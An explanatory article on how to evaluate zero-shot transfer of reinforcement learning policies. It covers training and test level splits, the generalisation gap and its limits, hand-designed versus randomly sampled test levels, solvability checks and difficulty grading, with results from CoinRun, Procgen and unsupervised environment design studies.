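# How to measure zero-shot transfer of learned policies: held-out environments, separation from training, and fair comparison

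## What it means to test a policy on environments it has not seen

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes actions, and sometimes receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. The result is a policy, a learned rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. Learned policies play video games, make simulated robots walk, and control real robot arms.

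A policy transfers zero-shot if it performs well in environments it never trained on, without further training there. To test this, researchers train the policy in one set of environments, stop the training, and score it in another set. Researchers in other areas of machine learning routinely test models on data they did not train on, such as new images for an image classifier, but the practice is more recent in reinforcement learning.

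### One game and its vocabulary

The small video game CoinRun illustrates the basic terms. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to measure how well agents cope with new environments. A character starts at the far left and must reach a single coin at the far right, avoiding stationary and moving obstacles that kill it on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the coin. An episode is one attempt, and it ends when the character dies, reaches the coin or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. The return is the total reward from an episode, so the average return in CoinRun is proportional to the share of attempts that succeed.

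Each particular layout is a level. Nobody draws CoinRun levels by hand. A program, the generator, takes a number, the seed, and works out from it how many sections the level has, how long and high they are and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always produces the same level. There are 2^32 seeds, a little over four billion, so a researcher can give an agent 500 levels to train on and still have an almost unlimited supply that it has never met. (Training has randomness of its own, and the number that fixes it is the training seed, a different thing.)

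A new episode can reuse a layout that the agent has already played a thousand times, so it does not necessarily test the agent on a new level. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, makes a similar point about robots, warning that new episodes with the same kitchen, objects and camera setup do not establish generalisation beyond those conditions.

### The formal statement

The standard mathematical description of a single level is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. A contextual Markov decision process describes many levels at once by adding a context c. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) presents a version in which every state has two parts, (c, s′). The context c stays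 constant throughout an episode, while s′ changes from step to step. In CoinRun, c is the level's seed, and s′ records the current positions of the character and enemies.

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built what is now the usual definition on this in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their definition, the context can change where an episode starts, how the world responds to actions, what the agent sees and what earns reward. The context can be a seed, a list of parameters such as colours and camera angles, or, in their medical example, the patient. The agent may or may not observe it; a CoinRun agent sees the screen but never the seed. Chance events inside an episode are not part of the context. If they were, every replay of a level with some randomness could count as a new level.

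A zero-shot policy transfer problem then has three ingredients: a contextual Markov decision process, a set of training contexts C_train and a set of test contexts C_test. The policy comes out of interaction with the levels in C_train, for a fixed number of steps or episodes. The aim is to make the following score as high as possible:

J_test(π) = average of R(π, c) over contexts c drawn from C_test

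Here π is the policy and R(π, c) is its expected return in the level that c specifies. The return is therefore averaged twice, first over random events within each level and then over levels.

Procgen, a suite of 16 games with generated levels that includes a version of CoinRun, fits the definition directly. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, recommend training agents on 200 levels for 25 million steps in the easy setting, so C_train is a list of 200 seeds. C_test is the full range of seeds, which includes the 200 training seeds, but they are a tiny fraction of it.

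The definition leaves the choice of both sets open. C_test may come from the same distribution as C_train or from a quite different one, and a policy that passes one test may fail the other. The claim that a policy generalises is therefore incomplete unless both sets are specified.

### What zero-shot rules out, and what it allows

Kirk and colleagues allow no additional training in the test levels and no data from them. This is stricter than some earlier evaluations. A 2018 benchmark built on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games let agents train for up to a million steps on the test levels before scoring them, which is reasonable to measure but is not zero-shot transfer.

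The policy may adapt within a single episode. Its parameters stay fixed, but it can base each action on everything that has happened in that episode so far, so its behaviour can change as it gathers information about the environment. The score is the return of that one episode.

In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, an agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and must name its category. It loses one point for each wrong answer and guesses again at the same picture, and the episode ends when it answers correctly. An agent trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, learned to give one fixed answer per picture. This works on training pictures, but when the agent misjudges a new picture, it repeats the same wrong answer until the episode runs out. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with a variant that guesses at random after a first mistake and another that works by elimination, trying its next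 most confident answer each time. All three agents had the same training performance, but both variants did better on new pictures. Elimination uses information from the test episode, which is legitimate.

A zero-shot test lets the agent adapt within an episode but not from one episode to the next. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, uses this criterion to separate the zero-shot setting from transfer learning and meta-reinforcement learning, which usually give the agent several episodes in the test environment to adjust. Papers often state the rule more briefly. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026), for instance, specifies that the agent receives no gradient updates during evaluation, meaning that its parameters stay fixed. That condition alone is too weak, because a policy that carries its memory from one test episode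 into the next also receives no gradient updates, yet it is learning from the test levels. *Physical AI* offers a better remedy by requiring every test protocol to specify the access it gives to demonstrations, exploration, memory updates and parameter changes.

The phrase "zero-shot reinforcement learning" often refers to a different problem, in which an agent must handle new reward functions at test time while the states and dynamics stay the same. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way. In Jeen's example, a thermostat controller that learned to hold a building at 22°C faces a new reward function if it must now hold the same building at 18°C, and a new environment if it must hold a different building at 22°C. Transfer to new levels involves new environments.

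### The generalisation gap and its limits

Besides the test score, researchers commonly report the generalisation gap, the average return on the training levels minus the average return on the test levels:

gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_test(π)

In the CoinRun experiments, agents that used a small neural network and trained on 100 levels scored 99.45 out of 100 on those levels and 66.79 on new ones. Someone who saw only the training score would have wrongly concluded that the agents could play new levels almost perfectly.

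A large gap between training and test scores is a useful warning, but a small one is much harder to interpret because it doesn't show how high either score is. Suppose a policy solves 90% of its training levels and 60% of the test levels. Its developers change the training method, and the new policy solves 70% of the training levels and 60% of the test levels. The gap has fallen from 30 points to 10, but only because the new policy does worse on the training levels.

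Real results mix the two effects. When Cobbe and colleagues raised the number of training levels for the small network from 100 to 4,000, the gap fell by 20.83 points. The test score rose by 11.56 points, which is real progress, but the other 9.27 points came from a lower training score. The gap can also put policies in the wrong order. The small network with 16,000 training levels had a gap of 1.66 and a test score of 87.58. A deeper network with only 2,000 levels had a gap of 6.90 and a test score of 90.92. (With such unequal training sets this is no fair contest between the networks, but it does show that choosing by the gap would mean choosing the worse policy.)

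The extreme case is a policy that has learned nothing and presses buttons at random. It does about equally badly everywhere, so its gap is about zero. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured this in several Procgen games. The table below includes two of them, CoinRun and Heist. In Heist, the player must collect keys and open locks to reach a gem. Both games give a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure.

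| Game and policy | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, random actions | 2.94 | 3.28 | −0.34 |
| CoinRun, agent after 8 million steps | 5.74 | 5.72 | 0.02 |
| Heist, random actions | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |
| Heist, agents after 8 million steps | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| Heist, agents after 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |

The random scores each have a standard error of about 0.24, so both random gaps are consistent with zero. The CoinRun agent fails more than four levels in ten, so its gap of 0.02 is not evidence of near-perfect transfer. It scores above chance, but not by much more than a policy that cannot see the screen could. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues put such a policy's CoinRun score at 5. They also note that some of their gaps are small only because the training and test scores are both poor.

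In Heist, the longer run raised the training score by about two and a half points but left the held-out score at the level of random play. The longer run also used more parallel copies of the game, so the extra steps may not be the only cause. The gap of 3.94 between training and held-out scores shows that the agents learned something specific to their training levels, but not that they failed to transfer anything. An agent that scored 9.94 in training and 6 on held-out levels would have the same gap and be far more useful.

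When the training and test levels come from different distributions, the test levels may be easier, and the gap between training and test scores can then be zero even though the policy fails to generalise. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the test score should come first, with the gap as a supplement, for instance to separate methods whose test scores are nearly equal. That seems right. As a further safeguard, Keshari suggests reporting the score of a random policy on both sets of levels, which takes minutes to measure.

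### Why the training score is not enough

For a long time most researchers could not have reported a gap, because they had only one set of environments. As late as 2019, Cobbe and colleagues described training and testing on the same environments as customary. The best-known benchmark, a collection of Atari video games, worked this way. This is fine if the aim is to master one particular game, but a high score alone does not show whether the policy learned a skill or memorised a series of moves.

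An experiment in the Procgen paper shows the problem clearly. A Procgen agent normally gets a freshly drawn level at the start of each episode, but here Cobbe and colleagues put the levels in a fixed order. Every episode began on level one, the agent moved to the next level only when it completed the current one, and any failure ended the episode. They used the easy difficulty and repeated the training with four seeds. In principle the agent could continue forever, but it rarely got past the 20th level in any of the games. They then tested the agents on levels in random order, changing nothing else.

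During training the agents appeared to improve, and in most of the games they became competent over the first several levels. On random sequences of levels their scores collapsed, and the researchers concluded that the agents had learned "almost nothing" about the wider distribution of levels. The small number of training levels helps explain this. An agent that seldom gets past the 20th level has in effect trained on about 20 levels, mostly the earliest ones, whereas closing the gap between performance on training levels and on unseen levels can take thousands. The important point for measurement is that this failure was not visible in the rising training curve.

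Cobbe and colleagues say that their fixed sequence roughly mimics how agents train on Atari games, but this comparison does not test Atari agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tests them directly, by running agents trained on the original games on altered, mostly easier versions. In *Freeway*, where a chicken must cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. Making the games easier matters because a lower score on a harder game might reflect only the difficulty. IMPALA, the deep-learning agent that held up best, still lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 chosen variations. People who had practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes improved on 13 of the 15.

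The researchers picked those 15 partly because most agents did badly on them, so 10 in 15 is not an estimate of how often agents fail in general. On a broader set of about 30 variations, performance still dropped for every type of agent, although IMPALA's average stayed above the human reference score. In *Pong*, agents play worse when the opponent stands still because they have learned to read the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball. *JAXtari* (2026) cites failures of this kind as a reason for rewriting the Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly.

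Training performance, however carefully measured, can favor a policy that does worse in new environments. Ghosh and colleagues give an imaginary example in which a robot zookeeper must find the otters in whichever zoo it is placed in. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so map-reading scores higher and training selects it. In new zoos the robot will misread some maps, and if it misreads more than one in twenty, peeking is the better policy. Running more episodes in the training zoos would not reveal this, because map-reading scores higher there.

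## Choosing and building the held-out test set

Choosing test levels starts with the wording of the claim. If the claim is "A policy that trained on mazes with 25 randomly placed blocks also solves mazes with 50", the test set is almost determined, because the claim specifies what changes and by how much.

Kirk and colleagues doubt that anyone can improve generalisation to every kind of difference between training and test levels, because a method that helps with one kind may do harm with another. For instance, a policy that ignores colour copes well with repainted levels but fails where colour is the only thing that distinguishes a key from a trap. They argue this by analogy with the "no free lunch" theorems (roughly, no learning algorithm beats the others on every possible problem) and do not prove it for policies. Either way, evaluators should decide what will vary before they build the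 test.

### When the seed is the only control

Many generators take only a seed as input. A researcher can generate level 4,017 but not the same level with wider gaps, and level 4,018 is no more similar to it than any other. The only meaningful choice is therefore how many levels to train on, and Kirk and colleagues distinguish three options.

The most demanding protocol is to train on a single level and test on the full range of seeds. They found no benchmark that does this with a generator controlled only by a seed, probably because it is too hard. For example, an agent trained on one dungeon in the game *NetHack* will meet creatures and objects in the next that it could not have learned about.

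A researcher can instead train on a small set of levels and test on the full distribution, as Procgen does with its 200 training levels. "Small" has no exact cutoff, but the set has to be limited enough that a policy could master it and still do badly on other levels. The test then measures how much the policy can learn about the full distribution from a limited sample.

The last option is to train on everything except some held-out seeds. Researchers commonly use this split with MiniGrid, a family of simple grid worlds. Kirk and colleagues think it mostly measures how well the training algorithm optimises, and that it tests zero-shot generalisation only in the weak sense of ruling out memorisation. They still want it to replace testing on the training levels as the default throughout reinforcement learning.

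In all three cases, the natural test set is the full range of seeds, and a random sample of seeds can be used to estimate performance on it. The results are not interchangeable, though, because a 90% success rate after training on 200 levels is evidence that a policy can generalize from few levels, while the same rate after training on millions of levels is not.

None of these splits shows which differences a policy can handle. If it fails on a third of the held-out levels, the cause might be their length, their enemies or their colours, and finding out means labelling the generated levels or separating these factors inside the generator. Levels from held-out seeds also share the generator's quirks with the training levels, so they cannot reveal whether a policy relies on those quirks. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend environments that combine random generation with direct control.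 In MiniHack, for example, a researcher can specify some parts of a level exactly and let the generator fill in the rest.

### When the researcher controls what varies

Direct control means that the researcher can set individual factors. These can be continuous, such as friction, counts, such as the number of blocks in a maze, or unordered categories, such as the type of object a robot must pick up. For each factor, the researcher chooses which values appear in training, then tests either inside that range (interpolation) or outside it (extrapolation). If the training levels never combine certain values of two factors, the researcher can also test those familiar values in new combinations.

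Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with friction and gravity. Half of the training levels vary friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and the other half vary gravity over the same range with friction fixed at 1. On a graph with friction on one axis and gravity on the other, the training levels form two lines that meet at a corner. The table shows where six possible test levels fall.

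| Friction | Gravity | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Interpolation |
| 1 | 1 | Interpolation |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | New combination |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | New combination |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation in friction |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Extrapolation in both |

The survey's general definition of new combinations does not quite match this example. It defines them as points inside the convex hull of the training levels, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them. Here the hull is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5), and both of the new combinations in the table lie outside it. The survey also describes new combinations in words, as values that appeared separately in training but never together, which fits the example and is easier to apply.

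Familiar values can also combine into an unfamiliar situation. The grip that a foot or wheel gets on level ground depends on friction multiplied by gravity. In training this product never falls below 0.5, but when both are 0.5 it is 0.25. A policy that fails there may do so because it has never moved on anything so slippery, rather than because it has trouble with new combinations. Whether a test level counts as interpolation therefore depends partly on which quantities the researcher uses to describe it.

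Kirk and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, expect tests to get harder in the following order. The examples are about a hypothetical robot that has learned to stack blocks.

1. Interpolation along an ordered factor: the robot has built stacks of three and five blocks and must build one of four.
2. New combinations that involve a category: it has handled red blocks and worked at a metal table, but never both at once.
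3. Extrapolation along an ordered factor: it must build a stack of eight.
4. Extrapolation to a new category: it must stack an object of a kind it has never handled.

This order is expected, not measured, and it is only partial. A friction of 1.01 is technically extrapolation, but it is surely an easier test than (0.5, 0.5). Difficulty also depends on how many factors change at once and how varied the training was. If training had varied both friction and gravity, even over a narrow band, the policy could have learned that they are independent, and every test in the table would be easier. Likewise, a policy trained with several different numbers of objects should handle a new number better than a policy trained with only one.

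The order affects how to read a failure. Nothing in the training levels determines the right behaviour at values far outside them, so Kirk and colleagues think that standard methods are unlikely to extrapolate at all without prior knowledge, built-in assumptions about what varies, or adaptation during the episode. A policy that fails to interpolate has a more basic problem. (Benchmarks that train on a single level and test on many do exist for environments with direct control, but they mostly change only what the agent sees, such as colours and backgrounds, because anything more would be too hard.)

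### Where the test levels come from

Once the researcher knows where the test levels should lie, someone has to produce them. Researchers working on unsupervised environment design (UED) have tried the main ways of doing this. UED methods automatically choose or generate training levels based on the learner's performance, in the hope that the resulting policies will cope with levels nobody anticipated.

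Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced the approach in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* and tested it mainly in grid mazes, where the agent sees only nearby squares and must find a goal. Of their six test mazes, two simply have a number of blocks outside the training range. A third, Four Rooms, has a number within that range but arranges the blocks in a tidy pattern that random placement would rarely produce, though the agent can usually walk almost straight to the goal. The last three, 16 Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze, are human designs that require long, indirect routes.

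In the hard mazes, agents trained with PAIRED, the UED method the paper proposes, reached the goal in 40% of trials in Labyrinth and 18% in Maze. Agents trained by domain randomisation, here on levels with randomly scattered blocks, never reached it in either. Scattered blocks hardly ever form corridors, so a random sample of such levels would probably not have shown this difference.

Hand-designed levels are usually few, and each is a single layout. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, used a similar collection of human-designed mazes but added two structured families, PerfectMaze and LargeCorridor, each with its own generator that produces a new configuration for every attempt. Training levels are built block by block, so no method trains on either family. The researcher therefore has an unlimited supply of test levels that differ in kind from the training levels.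 Researchers who train simulated four-legged robots can hold out whole types of terrain in the same way.

Jiang tested policies for a car-racing game on 20 tracks that replicate official Formula One circuits. The training generator defines each track as a smooth curve with at most 12 control points, which is too few to reproduce any of these circuits. The test tracks are therefore outside the training distribution by construction, and nobody has to judge whether they look different enough. They still share some features with the training tracks. Random tracks occasionally contain hairpin bends, which Jiang offers as one reason why domain randomisation did moderately well on the circuits.

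The remaining option is a large random sample from a generator. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) draws 10,000 random levels, keeps the solvable ones, and runs each policy for 10 episodes on every level. It then focuses on the small percentage of levels where that policy does worst.

### The dispute over hand-designed levels

Rutherford and colleagues proposed this procedure because they object to scoring agents on a small hand-designed set of levels, as UED research usually does. They argue that these levels are arbitrary, so performance on them does not represent performance in general. They also point out that a few hand-picked levels cannot test whether agents are robust even in the worst solvable levels, which is a central promise of UED.

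Jiang's results offer some support for the charge of arbitrariness. That collection contains two mazes called SixteenRooms and SixteenRooms2. Agents trained with PAIRED solved SixteenRooms in about 70% of attempts and never solved SixteenRooms2. Agents trained by domain randomisation solved them in about 90% and 70% of attempts, respectively. If the test set had included only one of these mazes, PAIRED would have looked either somewhat worse than domain randomisation or useless, depending on which maze it was.

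Rutherford and colleagues found that hand-designed Minigrid mazes did not reveal a real difference in the policies' worst-case performance. Most of the methods they compared did about equally well on those mazes. But on each method's own worst levels from the random sample, their proposed method, which trains on levels the agent solves sometimes but not always, was clearly ahead.

They concede that hand-designed levels show how agents perform on "human-relevant tasks". This is the main argument for keeping them, and it deserves more weight than a brief concession. A random sample measures performance only on the kinds of levels that one particular generator produces, and somebody chose that generator too. In the Minigrid experiments, it scatters up to 60 walls. Few people need a policy for randomly scattered walls, but an agent that cannot get through a labyrinth has an obvious shortcoming.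 A sample of 10,000 levels also can't be relied on to contain the true worst case, since it will probably not include a kind of level that turns up once in a million draws.

Hand-designed levels can also test changes that the random sample leaves out. In another experiment, Rutherford and colleagues trained groups of four simulated robots to reach their goals without colliding. Every map in the random sample had four robots, but the hand-designed maps had one, two, four or ten, so only the hand-designed set tested whether the policy could handle a different number of robots.

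Rutherford and colleagues report both kinds of result for most of their environments, which seems the best policy. Claims about reliability across a known distribution need the random sample, while claims about particular structures, such as corridors or real circuits, need levels that contain them. Where hand-designed levels are the right choice, researchers can copy them from an outside source, as Jiang did with the circuits, or generate many variants of each design. Either approach makes it harder to object that the researchers happened to draw levels that suited their method.

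### Making sure the levels are solvable

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that move through a grid of up to six rooms and follow instructions with several steps, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. The paper calls each pairing of a grid with an instruction a problem. Since the pairing fixes both the layout and what earns reward, each problem is one level in Kirk and colleagues' sense. The test problems are 150 designed by hand and a separate random sample of 10,000.

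The first check is whether each level can be solved. When the researchers sampled grids and instructions independently, only 2.7% of the problems were solvable, mostly because the instructions mentioned objects that the grid did not contain. Even a perfect policy would have scored only 2.7%. When they restricted each instruction to objects in its grid, the figure rose to 83.4%, which left about one problem in six impossible. Impossible levels especially distort scores based on a policy's worst levels, because those would be the impossible ones.

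In an ordinary maze the check is easy: a search program looks for any path from the start to the goal. Dennis and colleagues, for example, record the shortest path length and set it to zero if no path exists. Instructions and locked doors complicate matters. The procedure of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues works roughly as follows:

1. Split the instruction into the possible sequences of steps that would complete it.
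2. For each step, check whether the agent can reach the objects it needs.
3. If it cannot, open a locked door for which a matching key is within reach, and check again with the larger area.
4. Keep track of the different orders in which the doors could be opened, and accept the problem if at least one sequence works.

The order in which the agent opens doors matters because a later step may need a door that is still locked. If the agent has to go to a locked green door but has already unlocked the only one, it can no longer solve the problem.

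Even a careful check can miss problems. This one establishes what the agent can reach but does not count moves, so a competent agent might still be unable to finish a long instruction within the 512-step limit. Rutherford and colleagues checked that each robot in a group had a path of its own, but two robots that meet head-on in a narrow corridor may both have a path and still be unable to pass. Every level may also be solvable separately while no single policy can solve them all. Kirk and colleagues note that if the goal changes from level to level, the policy usually needs some indication of the current goal.

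Removing unsolvable levels changes the mix of those that remain. Among the independently sampled problems with six rooms and many objects, 30.9% of one-step instructions were solvable, but only 0.6% of five-step instructions were. In single rooms, almost no instruction longer than one step was solvable. A test set made by filtering these samples would consist largely of short instructions in large, crowded grids, even though the original sampler treated all lengths equally. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues instead drew their 10,000 test problems from the restricted sampler, partly because it gives a more diverse set. Comparing the composition of any test set before and after filtering is worthwhile.

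### Getting the difficulty right

A good test set has levels of graded difficulty, because levels that every method solves or every method fails don't help compare the methods. A level that every method fails might also be broken rather than very hard. The table gives solve rates for Jiang's mazes, averaged over 10 training runs. Robust PLR is a UED method that stores random levels on which the agent seems to have the most room for improvement, and trains only on those.

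| Test maze | Domain randomisation | PAIRED | Robust PLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SixteenRooms | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| LargeCorridor | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| PerfectMaze | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Domain randomisation and robust PLR perform so similarly on SixteenRooms that the difference may be chance, but they differ widely on Maze. PAIRED and domain randomisation tie on Maze only because both fail, so the easier mazes are needed to distinguish them.

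The difficulty of a test set also depends on the training levels. Jiang could have trained with up to 50 blocks per maze, as in earlier work. With that limit, domain randomisation and all the methods that replay stored levels solved nearly every test maze after about 500 million steps. Jiang judged this comparison uninformative and used 25 blocks for the main experiments. The test mazes stayed the same, but the simpler training levels made them hard again. This narrows the claim to transfer from sparse mazes to complex ones.

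Something similar happened with the 150 hand-designed problems. When most training problems were unsolvable, domain randomisation did far worse than the UED methods. When the restricted sampler supplied the training problems, domain randomisation caught up, and all the methods solved around 90% of the test set. The test set could distinguish the methods in the first comparison, but scores in the second were close to the maximum, so a tie there is weak evidence that the methods are equally good.

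When Rutherford and colleagues made their sample of Minigrid test levels easier by cutting the maximum number of walls from 60 to 30, the differences between methods almost disappeared, even on the worst levels. In JaxNav, their simulation of a wheeled robot that steers by laser range readings, halving the obstacles left a clear difference, because controlling the robot is difficult even in open space. The number of obstacles is therefore a good measure of difficulty in Minigrid but not in JaxNav.

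It is best to grade levels by properties that do not depend on the methods under comparison, such as the shortest path, the number of rooms or the length of the instruction. Keeping only the levels on which certain agents scored badly biases the set against those agents. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues graded the 300 problems that they used to tune their methods by number of rooms, number of objects and instruction length. They combined four numbers of rooms, three ranges for the number of objects and five instruction lengths, and took five solvable problems for each of the 60 combinations. A final test set could use the same design, which would let researchers see the instruction length or number of rooms at which a policy begins to fail.

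Their 150 test problems are less regular. Most of the grids follow the training layouts, but the designers scattered objects over several rooms, surrounded them with distractions or put them behind locked doors. Some instructions are longer than any in training or can be completed in more than one way. Others omit a necessary step, such as fetching a key. In one problem the agent must find a square without unlocking a particular blue door, because unlocking it makes the task impossible. Such problems test planning and exploration, which randomly sampled problems would do only by chance.

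However, only six of the 150 problems use a room layout different from the one in training, and the headline score is an interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results. A policy could fail all six with almost no effect on its score. The headline score is therefore good evidence of how a policy handles awkward arrangements of familiar rooms, but very little evidence of how it handles new layouts. The paper also reports results for each problem, so readers can check these six separately. A claim about a particular kind of change needs enough levels of that kind and a separate score for them.

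### Reference scores

A solve rate has a ceiling of 100% once the researcher has removed the impossible levels. Other scores are harder to interpret. On the Formula One circuits, robust PLR had an average return of 534, compared with 341 for domain randomisation. Robust PLR was clearly better, but neither number shows whether the policy drove the car well.

Jiang also ran AttentionAgent, the best published agent for the original game, on the same circuits. Its average of 477 was lower than robust PLR's, but on the Monaco circuit it scored 835 to robust PLR's 486. AttentionAgent's scores come from a single training run, which is too little to rank the two methods, but it does show that a much higher score is possible at Monaco. On the USA circuit, AttentionAgent scored −192 to robust PLR's 381, so it would be a poor reference for what is achievable there.

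Human players or a planning program can provide a more dependable reference. Blüml and colleagues' comparison with people who had practised the Atari games is a good model because it showed that the altered games had not become harder for everyone. A planner is easier to run on thousands of levels, and in a maze it can compute the shortest route exactly. But a planner that sees the whole map has an unfair advantage over an agent that sees only a few squares around it and must spend time exploring, so the planner's score is an upper limit that no policy should be expected to reach. For a realistic target, the human or planner should have the same view as the agent. A random policy gives the lower reference, as Keshari suggests for Procgen.

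### Freezing and publishing the set

The researcher should fix the test set before the final comparison and not change it afterwards. Dropping a level because it turned out to be too easy, or because a favoured method failed on it, makes the test set depend on the results. Trial runs to find levels that are too easy or broken should use separate policies and finish before the test set is fixed.

Publishing the test set lets others repeat the test and compare new methods on equal terms. Kirk and colleagues warn that a flexible environment makes it easy to evaluate methods under slightly different conditions, some of which may favour one method. For hand-designed levels, releasing the levels is enough. Rutherford and colleagues used the same Minigrid test mazes as JaxUED, a public software library for UED. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues released their code and offer their 150 problems for others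 to use.

Random samples and structured families need more documentation. A seed reproduces a level only with the same generator version and settings, so the list of seeds should come with both. The release should also include the solvability check, because a different check would keep different levels. If a family produces a new configuration for every attempt, as PerfectMaze does, two methods will be tested on slightly different mazes unless the researcher also fixes the sequence of seeds. Fresh seeds are still useful once developers have had time to tune their methods to the published ones.

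## When one generator makes both the training and the test levels

A common test of zero-shot transfer uses a single generator. Researchers train a policy on some seeds and score it on others. When Keshari audited the released code of twelve projects that use Procgen, eleven of them evaluated on held-out levels. The routine is still standard. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for instance, uses seeds 0 to 199 for training and every seed from 200 upwards for testing. (Two seeds can occasionally produce the same level, which is a separate problem.)

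A good score on held-out seeds shows that the policy did not merely memorise its training levels, but it does not establish what the policy learned instead.

### What held-out seeds establish

A policy that has only memorised its training levels does badly on new ones. Justesen, Rodriguez Torrado and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, trained agents on a game modelled on the dungeons of *The Legend of Zelda*, where the player must avoid enemies, fetch a key and leave through a door. Agents trained on only the first of five human-designed levels scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level, but between −0.58 and 0.07 on the other four. On three of those four, they did worse than random play.

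A policy can pass the test without treating all levels alike. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) trained Procgen agents on 200 levels per game, then fitted a simple classifier to the agents' internal activations. The classifier correctly identified the current level 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. A policy can evidently encode which training level it is playing and still have some skill that works on other levels, which is what held-out seeds measure.

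A bound that Garcin and colleagues take from earlier theoretical work connects the two:

gap(π) ≤ √( (2D² / n) × I )

Here n is the number of training levels and D is a constant that limits the size of returns. I is the mutual information between the policy and the training levels, which measures how much the policy's actions reveal about the level it is in. The bound on the gap therefore shrinks when researchers add training levels, or when the policy behaves less as though it had a separate plan for each one. In the Procgen experiments, an estimate of this information correlated with the measured gap at about 0.6. However, the bound applies only to the gap, and the training method that reduced the information most had the smallest gaps but also the worst test scores.

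The bound also assumes that training and test levels come from the same distribution, as they do when one generator makes both. It gives no guarantee for levels from other distributions.

### How many training levels it takes

Cobbe and colleagues measured how performance on new CoinRun levels depends on the number of training levels. They trained eight agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. They repeated the experiment five times with new training sets, and ran it with both the small network and the deeper one. Each score below is the percentage of levels solved, averaged over the five repeats.

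| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, held-out | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
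| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The small network overfits heavily with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and there is still a gap between its training and test scores at 16,000. With 4,000 levels, the deeper network's score on new levels is within two points of its training score. Both networks do best on new levels when the supply of training levels is unlimited, in which case an agent sees about two million different levels during training.

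The number of training levels needed varies from game to game. In a maze game from the same paper, the deeper network with an added memory solved 99.2% of its 16,000 training mazes but only 87.5% of new ones, and the gap did not disappear until about 128,000 mazes. Closing the gap also does not guarantee the best achievable score. In a harder variant of CoinRun with coins scattered over many platforms, the gap had almost closed at 6,400 levels, where the average return was 11.7 in training and 11.4 on new levels. With an unlimited supply of training levels, the return on new levels reached 15.9, so the return at 6,400 levels was more than a quarter below what was achievable.

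Beyond a certain point, adding training levels in that game also raises the training score, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set usually lowers it. Cobbe and colleagues later found the same pattern in many Procgen games. They explain that varied levels form a natural curriculum, in which skills learned on easy levels help the agent with harder ones. A larger set can therefore be easier to learn from.

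Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of the Procgen games for 200 million steps, and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. The usual protocols of 200 levels (easy) and 500 levels (hard) are therefore deliberately demanding. They chose 500 because it is near the point where generalisation begins to take effect, so some gap is expected.

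### What newer methods achieve

These curves date from 2019 and 2020, and part of the improvement since then has come from better networks. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) changes one step in the standard deep network for Procgen. Near its output, the standard network has a stack of small grids that record where in the image it detected various features, and it passes every cell to the next layer. *Impoola* instead averages each grid to a single number. Its largest network scored 17% higher on held-out levels than the standard one, with 35% fewer parameters.

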